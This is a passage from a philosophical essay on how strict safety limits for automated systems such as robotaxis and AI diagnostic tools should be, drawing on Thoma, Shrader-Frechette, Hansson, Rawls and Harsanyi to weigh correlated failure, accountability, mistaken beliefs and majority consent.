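This weakens Thoma's argument for minimizing expected harm, because she assumes that the outcomes of the repeated choices are independent. Suppose one shared condition decides all 100 rescues at the second type of accident, so that they all succeed or all fail. The expected number of people saved is still 150, but there is now a 50% chance of saving nobody, while choosing the first type would save 100 people for certain. Caution is then as reasonable as it was in the single case, and the designer can no longer cite the number of rescues as a reason to take the risk.

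Correlated failure therefore justifies special demands, though not obviously the lower crash rate that people ask for in surveys. A fleet could be five times as safe as human drivers in ordinary traffic and still stop all at once, as the one in Wuhan did. Requiring companies to release updates gradually and keep a fallback that doesn't depend on the same server would address this danger better than requiring a lower crash rate. Shared software also allows one correction to remove a fault from every car, which isn't possible with human drivers.

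Loss of control is a weaker reason. A robotaxi passenger can't slow down in fog as a driver can, but neither can a passenger in an ordinary taxi, and pedestrians control neither kind of car. Shariff and colleagues found that people want any stranger who drives them to be much safer than average. Automation does change whom passengers and pedestrians depend on. Douglas (2025) describes people as "at ethical risk" when they depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system and could be wronged or harmed if that person fails to meet their responsibilities. A town that can fine a reckless driver may have no power over a foreign company that changes its software overnight. This supports giving local authorities a say over software changes more than it supports a particular error rate.

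The right limit may also depend on whether anyone can be held responsible for errors. Thoma points out that it may be unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths if they build cautious cars to suit their users, and equally unfair to blame users for a hard choice made by a car designed to minimize total deaths. If nobody is clearly responsible, victims may get nothing and companies have less reason to prevent the next error. A law that makes the manufacturer pay is the obvious remedy, but until a country has one, and courts that enforce it, its people have a good reason to want fewer errors. Two countries with the same values could therefore reasonably set different limits because one has better courts.

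If people have reasons of this kind, they should demand less of machines once the problem is fixed. There is little evidence on whether they do. In the British welfare experiment, a right of appeal had no detectable effect on people's aversion, but that aversion was already small, and an appeal is only one way to hold someone responsible. For now, extra strictness seems justified for failures that can harm many people at once or leave victims without redress. Extra strictness about an isolated error is probably mostly bias if the machine's maker pays for the damage.

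### Preferences that rest on mistakes

People also hold false beliefs about machines and themselves. Many Germans overestimated the accuracy of existing scoring systems, and many American drivers think roads would be far safer if everyone drove as they do. It isn't obvious that a safety limit should reflect these false beliefs.

Shrader-Frechette distinguishes preferences from principles. People may prefer things that harm them, such as cigarettes, and a principle of equal treatment protects even people who don't want it. Uninformed acceptance of a risk therefore doesn't make it permissible to impose that risk. She is much more willing to respect an uninformed refusal, because experts who overrule a cautious public give it less protection than it asked for, often for the benefit of an industry.

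Her example is a 1987 dispute over limits the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed on emissions from steel mills' coke ovens. The industry's risk assessors objected that even the agency's upper estimate, one extra cancer per 1,000 residents over their lives, was only a 2% increase, too small to detect. Shrader-Frechette replies that the government typically regulated risks above one in a million, a threshold a thousand times lower, and that the assessors had said nothing about the residents' consent or compensation.

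This asymmetry between acceptance and refusal makes sense if refusing leaves people safer, as it would have near the steel mills. It doesn't make sense in the poor country, where a patient who refuses the X-ray program gets a doctor who misses three times as many diseases. She might refuse because she thinks doctors miss only 1 in 100. If she changes her mind on hearing the true figure, her refusal came from a mistaken belief and isn't evidence of how much machine error she tolerates. If she still wants a human doctor, she has a real preference that should count for her own treatment.

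However, a government should hesitate to call a public uninformed. Hansson notes that experts sometimes err, and that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong can be a large part of the risk. Someone who discounts a company's own safety figures may still understand the statistics well.

### Whether a majority can consent for those at risk

Even in a well-informed country, some people bear more of a risk than others. Requiring everyone's actual consent wouldn't work, because any resident could veto all the traffic in town. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Countries let majorities decide instead, but a majority may include few of the people at risk. In the British and American welfare experiments, people who didn't claim benefits were more willing than claimants to let an AI decide on claims.

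Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on risk, contrasts two answers. John Rawls thought people would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average, counting their chance of landing in each position. Suppose a new machine makes 80% of people better off by 5 points of well-being and 20% worse off by 10. For Harsanyi, the expected change is

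0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +2,

so people would accept the machine. For Rawls they would refuse it, because the worst position falls by 10. Imagined consent therefore can't settle the matter without a prior decision about how to treat risk, and countries may differ on that too.

Hansson's own view puts the individual first. In one of his cases, a chemical plant has a gas leak. A repairman could stop it but would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, or 10 expected deaths in total. Sending the repairman minimizes expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. Refusing would add about nine expected deaths, which many people would find too many. Still, the case shows that total expected deaths don't reflect how unequally a risk is shared.

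Under Hansson's fifth rule, a vote doesn't make a risk acceptable unless the arrangement is also fair to those who bear it. If 90% of a city votes for robotaxis because it wants cheap rides, the city still owes pedestrians who never ride a justification for the risk. It has a good justification if the taxis hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. If they hit more, the city would need to offer pedestrians something in return, such as safer crossings and guaranteed compensation, and even that might not be enough.

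A majority can still choose among arrangements that are fair to the people exposed, and it may choose a stricter limit than fairness requires. Voters in the poor country could allow the X-ray program because the patients who bear its errors also benefit from it. Voters in the rich country would have a much weaker case for using it to replace the specialists in public hospitals if taxpayers with private doctors benefited while everyone else bore the five extra missed diseases in every 100.
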